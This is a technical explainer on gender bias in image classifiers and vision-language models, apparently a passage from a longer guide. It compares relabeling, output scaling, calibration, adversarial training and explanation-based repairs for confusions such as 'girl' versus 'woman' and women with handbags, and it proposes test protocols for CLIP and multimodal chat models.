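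Companies that train large models can also balance the original data. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that balancing tended to improve CLIP's classification but could make the model worse at matching pictures with text. Better data filtering and a newer model design seemed to offset the loss.

### When to relabel or merge "girl" and "woman"

More pictures won't help much if people can't agree on the labels. CIFAR-100 already has 500 training pictures of girls and 500 of women, and new ones would have the same unclear age boundary. The COCO experiments above compared women with men, so they provide little evidence about confusion between girls and women. The choice of correction depends on why the labels are confused.

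Relabeling makes sense if people agree with each other but not with the dataset. Suppose five people label each of the 1,000 pictures. If at least four choose "woman" for a picture in the "girl" class, the developer should correct the label. If they split three to two, the developer can drop the picture or train on a divided label, such as 60% "woman" and 40% "girl".

Merging "girl" and "woman" is better if people disagree about the labels even for large, sharp photographs and the product doesn't need age. The developer should then merge "boy" and "man" as well, because a classifier that separates men from boys but not women from girls would also be demeaning. After merging, the classifier can no longer confuse the original labels, so a confusion score of zero doesn't show that the network has improved.

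Adding pictures is the right choice if the labels are clear but the network relies on features other than the ones that define them. For example, if tests confirmed that the network treats swimwear as the sign of a woman, adding pictures of women of known ages in everyday clothes could weaken that association.

### Choosing a change and checking it

| Cause of the error | First change to try | Side effect to look for |
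|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Relabel the pictures | Annotators who share the same stereotype |
| No clear boundary between labels | Merge them, if the product allows it | Loss of a distinction that users need |
| Too few pictures of a combination, such as men with handbags | Add real pictures, then generated ones | More false handbags for everyone, or new associations |
| Many more men than women with an object | Oversample, or remove pictures up to a ratio of about 2 | Lower accuracy, and bias from combinations of objects |
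| Unlabeled cues in the background | Repaint the people in all the training pictures | Altered objects and traces of painting |
| A biased starting network | Fine-tune on a corrected mix | Lower accuracy if the correction is too strong |

Whatever the change, the developer needs to show that it caused the improvement and that the improvement holds for new pictures:

1. Set aside a final test set before changing anything. It should contain real pictures, with enough men with handbags and enough handbags alone to measure error rates. No copy or edited version of a test picture should enter the training data.
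2. Correct the test labels without looking at the model's answers. For girl and woman, annotators should recheck all 200 test pictures. If they recheck only the 31 that the network got wrong, the score can only improve.
3. Train control networks on the original data and on a training set of the same size as the new one but with pictures added or removed at random. Train each version about five times.
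4. Choose the mix of pictures and the decision thresholds on separate validation pictures. Set the thresholds so that every network finds the same share of real handbags. In an earlier reanalysis, Wang and Russakovsky reduced measured amplification more by changing a threshold than Zhao and colleagues had with their 2017 repair.
5. Run the final test once. Report the true and false positive rates for handbags separately for women and men, the results for handbags alone, and the overall mAP. Check similar objects too, since a network that stops reporting false handbags may start reporting false backpacks.
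6. Repeat the test on a second dataset. Agarwal and colleagues trained networks on COCO pictures of cups and tested them on Open Images. With half of the training pictures, their selection beat a random one, with an average precision of 64.1 against 62.2. With a tenth of the pictures, it did much worse, at 38.3 against 47.7.
7. Have people check any edited pictures used as an extra test. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), five annotators reviewed pairs of face photos in which a program had changed the person's apparent sex, because some of the edits were poor.

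## Correcting the model's training or outputs

A developer who can't improve the training pictures can change how the network learns from them or adjust the scores it produces. Either is usually cheaper than collecting data. But some of these repairs lower the measured confusion without correcting any wrong labels, so a developer needs to know how each one works before trusting its results.

### Five ways to treat two labels differently

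Zhong and colleagues compared five methods, each aimed at a pair of confused labels such as "handbag" and "woman".

| Method | What it changes | Needs retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted augmentation | How often the two labels come up in training | Yes |
| Weighted batch normalization | The averages the network uses to rescale its internal values | Yes |
| Weighted loss | The penalty for confusing the two labels | Yes |
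| Distance regularization | How far apart the two labels are inside the network | Yes |
| Output scaling | The final scores of the two labels | No |

Retraining here means fine-tuning the existing network. On COCO, this took 6 more passes through the training data after the original 12. Each method has a setting, ρ, between 0 and 1, and a lower ρ makes a bigger change.

Weighted augmentation changes how often existing pictures are drawn, without creating new ones. It multiplies a picture's chance of being drawn by ρ if the picture has no target label. If ρ is 0.5 and the target labels include "woman" and "handbag" but not "dog", a picture of a woman or a handbag comes up twice as often as a picture of a dog.

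Batch normalization is a step in many networks that keeps internal values in a convenient range. For each batch of training pictures, the network calculates:

rescaled value = γ × (value − mean) ÷ √(variance + ε) + β

The network learns γ and β during training, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weighted version also runs a second batch that contains only the target labels, and mixes the averages of the two:

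mean = ρ × mean of the ordinary batch + (1 − ρ) × mean of the target batch

It does the same for the variance. This moves the borders between the target labels and the other labels toward the targets. In a small demonstration with three classes, the region of one class expanded into the regions of the other two. A picture near the border between "girl" and "woman" may therefore get a third label.

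Weighted loss works on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It adds a term for pictures of one target label that the network mistakes for the other:

new loss = ρ × loss on all pictures + (1 − ρ) × loss on the confused pictures

Distance regularization rewards the network for keeping the two labels apart:

new loss = ρ × ordinary loss − (1 − ρ) × distance between the labels

The distance is similar to DeepInspect's, but it uses each neuron's average output instead of the share of pictures that activate it. Tian made this change in 2020 because training requires a quantity that varies smoothly. For bias errors, the extra term instead penalizes the difference between two distances, such as man to skis and woman to skis.

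Output scaling multiplies the scores of the target labels by ρ. In a multi-label classifier, it does this only when the network predicts both labels, and in a single-label classifier, when the network predicts either one. It needs only the model's scores, so a customer can use it without the training data or access to the network's internals.

### Results for handbags and skis

The first two columns of numbers show the confusion between "handbag" and "woman". The last column shows the confusion disparity for skis, which is the difference between the confusion scores of "man" with "skis" and "woman" with "skis". Results for methods that retrain the network are averages of five runs.

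| Method | Handbag and woman | mAP | Man, woman and skis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.0402 | 0.6701 | 0.2521 |
| Ordinary extra training | 0.0394 | 0.6710 | 0.2501 |
| Weighted augmentation | 0.0442 | 0.6707 | 0.2437 |
| Weighted batch normalization | 0.0225 (probably a misprint) | 0.6707 | 0.1771 |
| Weighted loss | 0.0225 | 0.6707 | 0.1370 |
| Distance regularization | 0.0725 | 0.6700 | 0.1311 |
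| Output scaling | 0.0044 | 0.6698 | 0 |

Weighted batch normalization and weighted loss have the same handbag score (0.0225) and the same variation between runs (0.0059). But Zhong and colleagues rank batch normalization ahead of weighted loss on confusion, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake. The mistake is most likely in the batch normalization row, whose true average may be about 0.01. In single trial runs with the same settings, Zhong and colleagues got 0.0092 for batch normalization and 0.0203 for weighted loss, and only the second is close to 0.0225. Tian (2021), in *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software*, got 0.006 and 0.021 in earlier runs with somewhat different settings.

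Weighted augmentation didn't help with handbags, and a strong setting (ρ = 0.1) made the confusion much worse, raising it to 0.1435 in a single run. Tian explains that COCO's confused labels often appear in the same pictures. Showing the network more women and more handbags also shows it more women with handbags, which strengthens the association.

Distance regularization reduced the confusion between "person" and "bus" from 0.238 to 0.008, but it nearly doubled the confusion between "handbag" and "woman". Zhong and colleagues suggest that handbags and women were already far apart inside the network, which left little to gain. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not the large increase. For skis, the method had the lowest average score of any that retrained the network, but its results varied by 0.056 between runs, compared with 0.021 for weighted loss.

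Weighted loss is the most convincing of the five methods on COCO. It lowered both scores by more than 40%, with about the same mAP as ordinary extra training. In one published example, the original network labeled a woman on skis a man, and the repaired network labeled her correctly. But the disparity score combines several kinds of error, so we can't tell from its fall from 0.2521 to 0.1370 how many women on skis now get the right label.

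### How output scaling reaches zero

Output scaling has the best scores in the table and requires the least work. It gets those scores by suppressing labels. Here are three invented pictures, with a decision threshold of 0.5 and ρ at 0.7:

| Picture | Score for "woman" | Score for "handbag" | Reported before | Reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman without a handbag | 0.93 | 0.58 | Woman, handbag | Woman |
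| Woman with a handbag | 0.93 | 0.66 | Woman, handbag | Woman |
| Woman with a handbag, seen from behind | 0.68 | 0.66 | Woman, handbag | Neither |

Only the first change corrects an error. In the second picture, the model no longer reports a handbag that is really there, and in the third it no longer reports the handbag or the woman. Multiplying by 0.7 has the same effect as raising the threshold to 0.71 for both labels, but only in pictures where the model reports them together.

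With ρ at 0.5, even a perfect score of 1 drops to 0.5, which isn't above the threshold. The model can never output the two labels together, so type 2 confusion must be zero. The published scores fit this. For skis, the disparity was 0.2122 with ρ at 0.7 but exactly 0 at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The disparities for "person" and "bus" dropped to exactly 0 in the same way.

The perfect result for skis therefore doesn't mean that the network learned to recognize women who ski. If the threshold was 0.5, the disparity is zero because the network stopped reporting skis with anyone. A woman on skis whom it had labeled correctly before the repair would now get neither "woman" nor "skis", and a man on skis would lose both of his labels too.

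The mAP barely reflects this, for two reasons. It depends only on how the model ranks pictures, not on whether a score is above the threshold. It also averages over 81 labels, and scaling changes the scores of only two or three of them. In the handbag repair, mAP fell by 0.0003. The other 79 labels kept their scores, so "handbag" and "woman" together must have lost about 2.4 points of average precision (0.0003 × 81). In the skis repair, three labels together lost about 6.5 points.

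A tester therefore has to check recall for women. In the earlier invented handbag test, the model found 350 of 500 real handbags in pictures of women and reported false ones in 120 of 6,000 pictures. Suppose scaling reduces the false reports to 20, but the model now finds only 200 of the real handbags. The false positive rate falls from 2% to 0.3%, but recall falls from 70% to 40%, below the 45% for men, whose pictures the repair doesn't touch. The tester should also check how often the model still reports "woman" in pictures of women with handbags, since scaling can remove that label too.

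Output scaling could still be useful for the more modest goal of bringing the false positive rate for women close to the rate for men. A developer could choose ρ on validation pictures to do this. Zhong and colleagues compare output scaling to a method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that gives each group its own threshold to make error rates more equal. The model would still need stronger evidence to label a woman's handbag than a man's, and the developer would have to justify that difference.

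### Scaling can't turn "girl" into "woman"

For girls and women in CIFAR-100, output scaling with ρ at 0.1 reduced confusion from 0.155 to 0.105, or from 31 to 21 of the 200 test pictures. Accuracy fell from 0.6998 to 0.6976, or 22 fewer correct answers in 10,000. This seems like a small loss, but the method's design makes it look much worse.

Scaling multiplies the scores for "girl" and "woman" by the same number, so whichever was higher stays higher. Suppose a picture of a woman scores 0.44 for "girl", 0.41 for "woman" and 0.06 for "boy". After scaling, the scores are 0.044, 0.041 and 0.06, and the classifier outputs "boy". No value of ρ would make it output "woman". All 10 pictures that are no longer confused moved to a wrong third label.

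Scaling also makes some correct labels wrong. A picture of a woman with scores of 0.70 for "woman" and 0.10 for "man" becomes "man", because scaling reduces the 0.70 to 0.07. Only pictures of girls and women can lose a correct label this way, since the method changes a label only if the network has chosen "girl" or "woman". So if the total number of correct answers fell by 22, at least 22 of the 200 pictures of girls and women lost a correct label. The number could be higher, because scaling may also have corrected some other pictures, such as boys whom the network had labeled "girl".

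The 22 may be wrong, because Zhong and colleagues give the original network's accuracy as 0.6998 in one place and 0.6988 in others. Scaling with ρ at 0.9, which should change almost nothing, gave 0.6987, so 0.6988 is more plausible. If it is right, at least 12 pictures of girls and women lost a correct label, more than the 10 confusions that disappeared. Average recall for the two classes fell by at least 6 percentage points, or 11 if 0.6998 is right.

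The study considers an error repaired if it falls by more than 25% and overall accuracy falls by less than 1%. This result meets that standard, since confusion fell by 32% and accuracy by about 0.3%. But no girl or woman gained a correct label, and at least a dozen lost one.

The method can worsen the score it targets. When the researchers scaled "girl", "woman" and "boy" by ρ = 0.1 to reduce the disparity among them, the disparity rose from 0.07 to 0.095. A smaller ρ of 0.01 reduced it to 0.045.

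The methods that retrain the network did little better on this pair. Ordinary extra training reduced confusion to 0.143 and raised accuracy to 70.5%. Weighted batch normalization averaged 0.124, a difference from ordinary training that could be due to chance. Distance regularization reached 0.121, but its accuracy was only 68.2%. Weighted loss, the best method on COCO, was unstable on the small single-label pictures, and the network alternated during training between many mistakes in one direction and many in the other. The limited improvement fits the earlier evidence that blurry pictures and a vague age boundary cause part of this confusion, since a penalty cannot add information that a picture lacks.

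### Calibrating predictions to the training data

Zhao and colleagues had proposed a different adjustment in 2017. Instead of changing scores for one pair of labels, it makes the predictions for a whole set of pictures match the gender proportions in the training data. For every object, it requires that:

b − 0.05 ≤ predicted men with the object ÷ predicted people with the object ≤ b + 0.05

Here b is the share of men among the training pictures that show the object with a man or a woman. The network they used gives a score to each combination of a gender and a set of objects, such as "man with keyboard", and picks the highest. The calibration works as follows:

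1. Calculate b for each object from the training labels.
2. Run the model on all the new pictures and let it pick the best combination for each.
3. Count the predicted men and women for each object, and find the objects outside their limits.
4. Add a penalty to the combinations that are too common, in proportion to how far the count is over the limit.
5. Let every picture pick its best combination again with the penalties included.
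6. Repeat until all the objects are within their limits or 100 rounds have passed.

Suppose 70% of the people with keyboards in the training data are men, so the upper limit is 75%. In a new set, the model predicts 83 men and 17 women with keyboards, 8 men over the limit. The penalty increases by a tenth of the excess, or 0.8. Any picture where "man with keyboard" outscored "woman with keyboard" by less than 0.8 now switches to "woman" or to another combination. If 78 men remain, the excess is 3 and the penalty rises to 1.1. If too many pictures switch, the penalty shrinks again.

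The procedure never uses the true labels of the new pictures. On COCO's test pictures, it reduced mean amplification by 47.5%, from 0.040 to 0.021. The number of objects outside their limits fell from 38 to 16, out of 66, and mAP hardly changed (from 45.40 to 45.38). On the development pictures, amplification fell by only 31.3%.

The method switches the gender labels on the pictures with the closest scores, whether or not they show women. The mAP averages over objects, so it doesn't measure whether more people were given the right gender label. The method also aims only to match the training data's imbalance. If men make up 90% of the people with surfboards in that data, a calibrated model will still predict men for 85% to 95% of them. The method also needs a large set of pictures at once, which a photo app that labels one upload at a time doesn't have.

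Wang and colleagues applied the same calibration and measured the result with leakage, which is how well a second model can guess gender from the predicted objects. Amplification on this measure was 12.85 points before calibration and 13.15 after. The increase is too small to mean much, but calibration clearly didn't reduce amplification. This is compatible with the 2017 result because calibration changes how often "man" and "woman" appear with each object, which is what the 2017 score counts. Leakage depends only on the objects, and calibration leaves most of those as they were. For example, if a network reports handbags mainly for women, changing some of its gender labels will improve the totals but won't remove the handbags it reported wrongly.

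### Training the network to discard gender cues

The alternative that Wang and colleagues proposed is adversarial training. A second network, called a critic, learns to guess a person's gender from the classifier's internal values. The classifier meanwhile trains to recognize objects and to make the critic fail:

classifier's loss = object loss − λ × critic's loss

The critic's loss is high when its guesses are bad, so subtracting it rewards the classifier for discarding information about gender. The setting λ determines how much weight this gets relative to recognizing objects. The researchers first trained the classifier's final layer, then trained the critic so that its guesses would be useful. They then trained the two against each other. The method requires gender labels during training but not afterwards.

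They tried the critic at three points in a ResNet-50: the picture, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer, just before the network scores the objects. They also tested simpler versions of the idea, which blur or black out people before the pictures enter the network. The table gives leakage amplification in points and the F1 score.

| Method | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 9.93 | 53.75 |
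| Face blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81 |
| Person blurred | 8.20 | 50.26 |
| Person blacked out along the outline | 5.96 | 48.72 |
| Person blacked out with a box | 5.29 | 41.81 |
| Critic on the picture | 8.02 | 52.82 |
| Critic on a middle layer | 6.54 | 51.08 |
| Critic on the last convolutional layer | 4.57 | 52.54 |

With the critic on the last convolutional layer, amplification fell by more than half and F1 fell by only 1.21 points. No other method in the table reduced amplification as much, and all but one of them lowered F1 more. Hiding the face barely reduced amplification, presumably because clothing, hair and the surroundings still showed the person's gender. Blacking out a whole box did reduce it, but F1 fell by 12 points because a box over a person also covers whatever the person is holding, including objects the model needs to recognize, such as handbags.

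Because random mistakes also reduce leakage, the researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the network's internal values and recorded how amplification and F1 fell together. Adversarial training consistently did better than adding noise, but none of the other approaches did, including blurring and masking people.

The method also worked on the model that predicted gender along with the objects, where calibration had failed. Amplification there fell from 12.85 to 4.81 points, and on the activities in imSitu from 20.47 to 6.63.

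Balancing the training data alone left amplification at about 10 points. Adding the critic reduced it to 2.51, the lowest result on COCO, but F1 dropped to 38.98. Most of that drop comes from training on the balanced set, which is much smaller than the original and gave an F1 of 42.89 without the critic. A developer who has only COCO would do better to keep all the images and accept amplification of 4.57.

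Low amplification isn't enough to show that the network treats women's and men's handbags alike. A handbag is a strong clue to gender, so a network trained to hide gender could do so partly by failing to detect handbags that are there. Wang and colleagues compared each object's F1 before and after the correction and found that none fell disproportionately. But those scores combine women and men, so the F1 for handbags might stay the same even if recall fell for women's handbags and rose for men's.

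### Training with corrected explanations

A person can also correct which parts of an image a model relies on. A program draws a heat map of the areas that most influenced the label, the person marks the areas that shouldn't matter, and the network trains on that feedback. In principle, this could stop a network from labeling someone a man because there is a snowboard in the image.

In 2026, Satriani and colleagues tested the idea with EfficientNet-B0, a network from 2019, which had to predict gender in their hand-selected COCO pictures of one woman or one man. They simulated human feedback with COCO's outlines of people, treating everything outside the outline as irrelevant.

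They used this feedback in two ways. They added copies of some pictures with the same label but a distorted background, for instance with inverted colors, so that the background became a less reliable clue. They also added a penalty to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ (effect of each irrelevant pixel on the output)²

A hybrid method combined the two. Different ways of choosing pictures and drawing heat maps brought the total to 22 versions to compare with ordinary training.

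The networks did focus more on people. The share of the heat map that fell on the background dropped from 74% with ordinary training to as little as 49% with the hybrid. However, 20 of the 22 versions scored below the 74.58% accuracy of ordinary training.

As evidence of greater fairness, Satriani and colleagues point to how the errors divide between women and men. With ordinary training, women accounted for 53.8% of the errors and men for 46.2%. In the version they use as their example, the split was 52% to 48%. But that version's accuracy was 66.10%, so the number of errors rose for both:

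| Errors per 100 test pictures | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.7 | 11.7 | 25.4 |
| Copies with distorted backgrounds | 17.6 | 16.3 | 33.9 |

The gap in errors between women and men shrank by about half an error per 100 pictures, but errors rose for both groups, by four per 100 for women and nearly five for men, so it is hard to call the result fairer. In five of the 22 versions, the gap was wider than with ordinary training.

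The best version reached 75.42%, which the study presents as a sign that better explanations needn't reduce accuracy. The test was too small to support this. The accuracies for ordinary training and for all six versions with distorted copies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 118 pictures, but not out of the 257 in the stated test set. If the test had 118 pictures, the improvement from 74.58% to 75.42% is one more correct answer, 89 instead of 88.

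The disappointing accuracy fits Bhargava's earlier finding that a classifier still mislabeled women more often than men when it was given only the area inside the person's outline. Forcing a network to base its predictions on the person doesn't help if the misleading cues are on the person. The simulated feedback counted clothing as relevant, so nothing discouraged the network from relying on dresses. Real people might give better feedback, for example by marking a dress as irrelevant to whether a picture shows a handbag, but the experiment didn't test that.

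### Checks for a repaired model

After a correction, the first thing to check is whether the errors moved to other classes. Zhong and colleagues checked this for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. After output scaling or weighted batch normalization, the network confused the two animals less in both directions but mistook more of them for other classes. Weighted batch normalization spread these new errors fairly evenly. With distance regularization, the network labeled more pictures from many classes "dog" or "frog". The researchers conclude that reducing confusion for one pair always makes something else worse.

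For girls and women, the whole row of the confusion matrix shows whether a repair worked. Here are invented results for 100 pictures of women:

| Label given | Before | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 60 | 68 | 52 |
| Girl | 21 | 11 | 11 |
| Man | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Boy | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Anything else | 10 | 10 | 14 |

Both repairs remove 10 cases of women labeled "girl". Repair A gives most of those women the right label. Repair B gives none of them the right label and mislabels eight more women, many of them as men or boys. A tester who looked only at the confusion between "girl" and "woman" would see no difference between the repairs.

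A multi-label repair needs a similar comparison, with a few additions:

- **Both labels together.** Report recall for "woman" in pictures with and without handbags, and count the pictures in which the model correctly reports both labels. That count is the quickest way to catch a repair that works by never reporting them together.

- **Ordinary extra training.** The control network should get the same amount of further training as the repaired one. Distance regularization seems to cut the confusion between girls and women by 22%, but only by 15% in this comparison, and it gets 233 fewer pictures right out of 10,000.
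- **A measure the repair didn't target.** Calibration nearly halved the score it was built to reduce and left leakage unchanged. Separate error rates for women and men are the best second measure.
- **New pictures.** Settings such as ρ need separate validation pictures, just as thresholds do. The output-scaling scores from the search for the best ρ match the final published ones to four decimal places, which suggests that Zhong and colleagues used the same pictures for both. The chosen settings may therefore look somewhat better than they would on new photographs.

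## Testing models that accept any label or answer in words

The confusion matrix for a classifier with a fixed list of labels covers every answer the classifier can give. An open-vocabulary model such as CLIP has no list until somebody writes one, and a multimodal chat model can answer in any words. A tester can still measure how often such a model calls a woman a girl or reports a handbag that isn't there, but the tester's choice of labels and questions affects the result.

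### How CLIP compares a picture with labels

CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million pictures and their accompanying texts from the internet, so that a picture's embedding would be close to that of its own text and far from the others. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains how this produces a classifier. The user writes the possible labels, and the program calculates the cosine similarity between the picture and each label, which is higher the more closely their embeddings point in the same direction. It then turns the similarities into probabilities:

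probability of a label = exp(c × its similarity) ÷ Σ exp(c × similarity)

The sum runs over all the labels on the list. The network learns the constant c during training, up to a limit of 100. At that limit, tiny differences matter a lot, as in these invented figures for a picture of a woman:

| Label | Similarity | Probability with two labels | Probability with three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.260 | 73% | 39% |
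| Girl | 0.250 | 27% | 14% |
| Young woman | 0.262 | Not on the list | 47% |

Adding the third label changes the answer from "woman" to "young woman", although the picture and the model are the same. "Woman" is still 2.7 times as probable as "girl", so the ratio of two labels' probabilities is a steadier measure than either probability alone.

OpenAI's researchers saw a much larger effect in 2021, when they had CLIP classify 10,000 photos of faces. The possible labels were 14 combinations of race and gender, four non-human labels such as "animal" and "gorilla", and three crime-related labels such as "thief". CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the male faces and 9.8% of the female ones. Because young people got the offensive labels most often, the researchers added the label "child" and ran the test again. The table shows the share of photos given a crime-related or non-human label.

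| Age | Without "child" | With "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Evaluating CLIP* that the choice of labels is a key influence on how the model's biases appear. But adding the label "child" didn't remove the offensive associations. A new label can only take photos away from the other labels, so any photo that matched "thief" better than all 14 combinations of race and gender still did. The drop in offensive labels means that many of these photos matched "child" even better.

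The difficulty of the test also depends on the competing labels. CLIP picked the right description for 91.8% of a set of surveillance images, but for only 51.1% when the researchers added a nearly correct one, such as one that described a white car as red. "Girl" and "woman" are similarly close, so a test that offers only "woman", "dog" and "bus" will make a model look better than it is.

The wording of the labels also affects results. Putting labels into phrases such as "a photo of a girl" and averaging over several phrasings raised CLIP's accuracy by an average of almost 5 percentage points across 36 datasets.

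These probabilities work for choosing between "girl" and "woman", but not for checking whether a picture contains a handbag. They add up to 1, so an umbrella in the picture lowers the probability of "handbag" even if a handbag is also there. For objects, a tester can instead compare each label's raw similarity to the picture with a threshold chosen on separate validation pictures.

The threshold has to be chosen carefully, because the same score can be more reliable for one gender than for the other. Hall and colleagues found gaps in average precision in CLIP and two systems built on it. They also compared those two systems' confidence with their accuracy, and for many objects the mismatch was larger for one gender. Suppose that when a system reports a handbag with a score of 0.6, the handbag is really there 60% of the time in pictures of women and 40% of the time in pictures of men. A threshold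 of 0.6 then lets through less reliable reports for men. The researchers measured only the size of the mismatch, so their results don't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

Hall and colleagues also found that many of the gaps matched gender associations in word2vec, an older model that learned word meanings from text alone. They suggest that bias in language may carry over into image recognition. That is plausible, but the match could also arise because photographs and news articles both reflect who wears neckties.

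### How a chat model answers

A multimodal chat model divides a picture into patches, turns each patch into an embedding, and processes these together with the words of the question. It then calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks a word, and repeats this until the answer is complete. It writes a caption the same way when asked to describe the picture.

Whether a bias shows up can depend on how the tester phrases the question. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated pictures of people whose gender wasn't visible, covering 15 occupations, and showed the pictures to four open models. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used neutral words. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four answered "male" for every firefighter and for 88% to 97%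 of the hairdressers, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women.

These results show that two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one asked an open question and the other forced a guess. They aren't error rates, since the pictures have no right answer.

A question can also reveal the person's gender. *Worst of Both Worlds* (Srinivasan and Bisk, 2021) reports the closest published test to the handbag case. It used VL-BERT, an early model that fills in a missing word in a caption with the help of a picture. The caption said that a woman, a man or a person was carrying something, and the missing word was "purse". Compared with "person", "woman" made "purse" more probable and "man" made it less probable. When the caption said "person", the model was still more confident about "purse" if the picture showed a woman.

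The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six pictures of women and six of men per object, but the design is useful. If a tester asks whether "this woman" has a handbag, a false "yes" could come from the picture or from the word "woman". Asking whether there is a handbag in the picture avoids this ambiguity.

Even small changes in wording can change a test's result. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) found that, for text-only models, rewording 40 test sentences while keeping a similar meaning changed the conclusion about bias for 13 of them. In nine of those cases, a significant bias disappeared.

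### Turning free text into labels

The tester has to convert each caption into labels to count its errors. The invented captions below all describe the same picture of an adult woman without a handbag.

| Caption | Person label | Handbag |
|---|---|---|
| A woman waits at a bus stop. | Woman | Not mentioned |
| A person in a red coat stands by the road. | Neutral | Not mentioned |
| A girl without a handbag waits for a bus. | Girl | Correctly absent |
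| A young lady holds a tote bag. | Woman, if the rules say so | Depends on whether tote bags count |
| A woman or teenage girl carries a purse. | Unclear | False report |

A program that only searches for the word "handbag" would get the third and fifth captions wrong. A caption that doesn't mention a handbag also isn't a claim that there is none, so captions can show false reports of handbags but are a poor way to measure missed ones.

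The rule for scoring neutral words can change the result most. Xiang and colleagues searched captions for gendered words, counting a caption that mentioned both genders as an error and one that mentioned neither as correct. A model that always writes "person" makes no errors under that rule, so they also reported how often each model mentioned gender, as other testers should.

In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) used word lists to sort COCO pictures into male, female and neutral by their captions. The results matched crowd workers' labels for only 66.3% of the pictures.

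### When the prompt contains examples

People often include a few captioned pictures in a prompt to show a chat model what kind of answer they want. In September 2026, Xiang and colleagues published a test of whether the gender of the people in these examples matters. They gave six fairly small open models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, up to eight examples showing only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. They repeated each test five times with different examples.

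The effect was largest when the models had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person at work. In sentences that involved a second person, such as a doctor's patient, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women. In sentences about an object, such as a doctor's stethoscope, MiniCPM-o 2.6 had an error rate 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men when it had no examples. After eight examples of women, its error rate was 27.2 points higher for men.

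The effect on captions was much smaller. The largest difference for women was in Phi-3.5-vision, which got their gender wrong 2.25% of the time after examples of men and 0.79% after examples of women. Standard caption-quality scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the shift. Replacing the example photos with generated pictures reduced the gap between women and men in most models, but always by less than a percentage point.

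When three of the models answered questions about pictures, the gender of the people in the examples made almost no difference. Xiang and colleagues conclude that it matters only if the answer contains gendered words. If they're right, a yes-or-no question about a handbag should be fairly safe. But they didn't test examples in which only the women had handbags, which could directly teach a model to associate handbags with women.

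### A protocol for the two cases

The questions below cover both running cases. The control questions test whether a model gives the same answer regardless of the picture.

| | Girl and woman | Handbag |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for CLIP | "Girl", "woman", "boy" and "man", then the same list with "child" and "person" | "Handbag", compared with a threshold |
| Open question | Describe the person in this picture. | List the objects in this picture. |
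| Question with a neutral option | Is this a girl, a woman, a boy or a man, or is it unclear? | Is there a handbag in this picture? Answer yes, no or unclear. |
| Forced choice | The same question without "unclear" | The same question without "unclear" |
| Control | The same question without a picture | The same question about an object that is clearly absent, such as a refrigerator |

A tester would then proceed as follows:

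1. Collect pictures with reliable labels. FHIBE, which records real ages, suits the test for women called girls. The handbag test needs women and men with and without handbags, and people should check the object labels by hand.
2. Write at least three wordings of each question before looking at any answers, and vary the order of the options. Leave gender out of the questions about objects.
3. Ask every question in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't act as examples. If the product's own prompt contains examples, keep them, because they affect its users too.
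4. Repeat each question about five times if the model picks its words partly at random. Record the model version, the settings and the date.
5. Convert the answers with rules written in advance, and have two people check a sample.
6. Report every wording separately. For women, give the shares called "woman", "girl", something neutral and something else, and do the same for girls. For handbags, give true and false positive rates for women and men.

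Collecting five answers for each of 500 pictures shows how consistent the model is, but the sample size is still 500. Konavoor and Dandekar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the pictures within each gender. They also swapped the gender labels to see how large an association would appear if gender played no role. Both methods would work here.

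Here are invented false positive rates from 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, none with a handbag:

| Question | Women | Men | Gap, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a handbag in this picture? | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.8 ± 1.6 points |
| Can you see a handbag or purse? | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8 ± 1.8 points |
| Is this person carrying a handbag? | 4.4% | 1.4% | 3.0 ± 2.1 points |

All three gaps are in the same direction, but only the last is clearly larger than chance would explain. A tester who tried only one wording could have reported either no bias or a false positive rate for women three times that for men, depending on which one they chose.

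Published results of this kind are hard to find for current chat models, even in work from late 2026. Tests of gender bias mostly measure something else. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (September 2026) includes the labels "girl" and "boy", but the models had to guess who wrote a text. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) covers 22 models that accept pictures, but asks about personality, skills and occupations. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) lists handbags among the objects associated with women in a benchmark for a tool that identifies which visual features a model relies on.

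### Which way the influence runs in captions

Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure separates the influence of gender on objects from the influence of objects on gender, but only for fixed labels. In 2025, Nair and colleagues introduced DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning), which makes the same separation for captions.

To measure the influence of gender on objects, they hide the gendered words in the captions and train an attacker to guess each person's gender from the rest. They then weight its accuracy by how common the object and the gender are:

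bias = attacker's accuracy × P(object word) ÷ P(gender)

They calculate this for the captions people wrote (H) and those the model wrote (M):

DBAC = (M − H) ÷ (M + H)

To measure the influence of objects on gender, they hide the object words instead. A positive score means the model's captions are more biased than the human ones.

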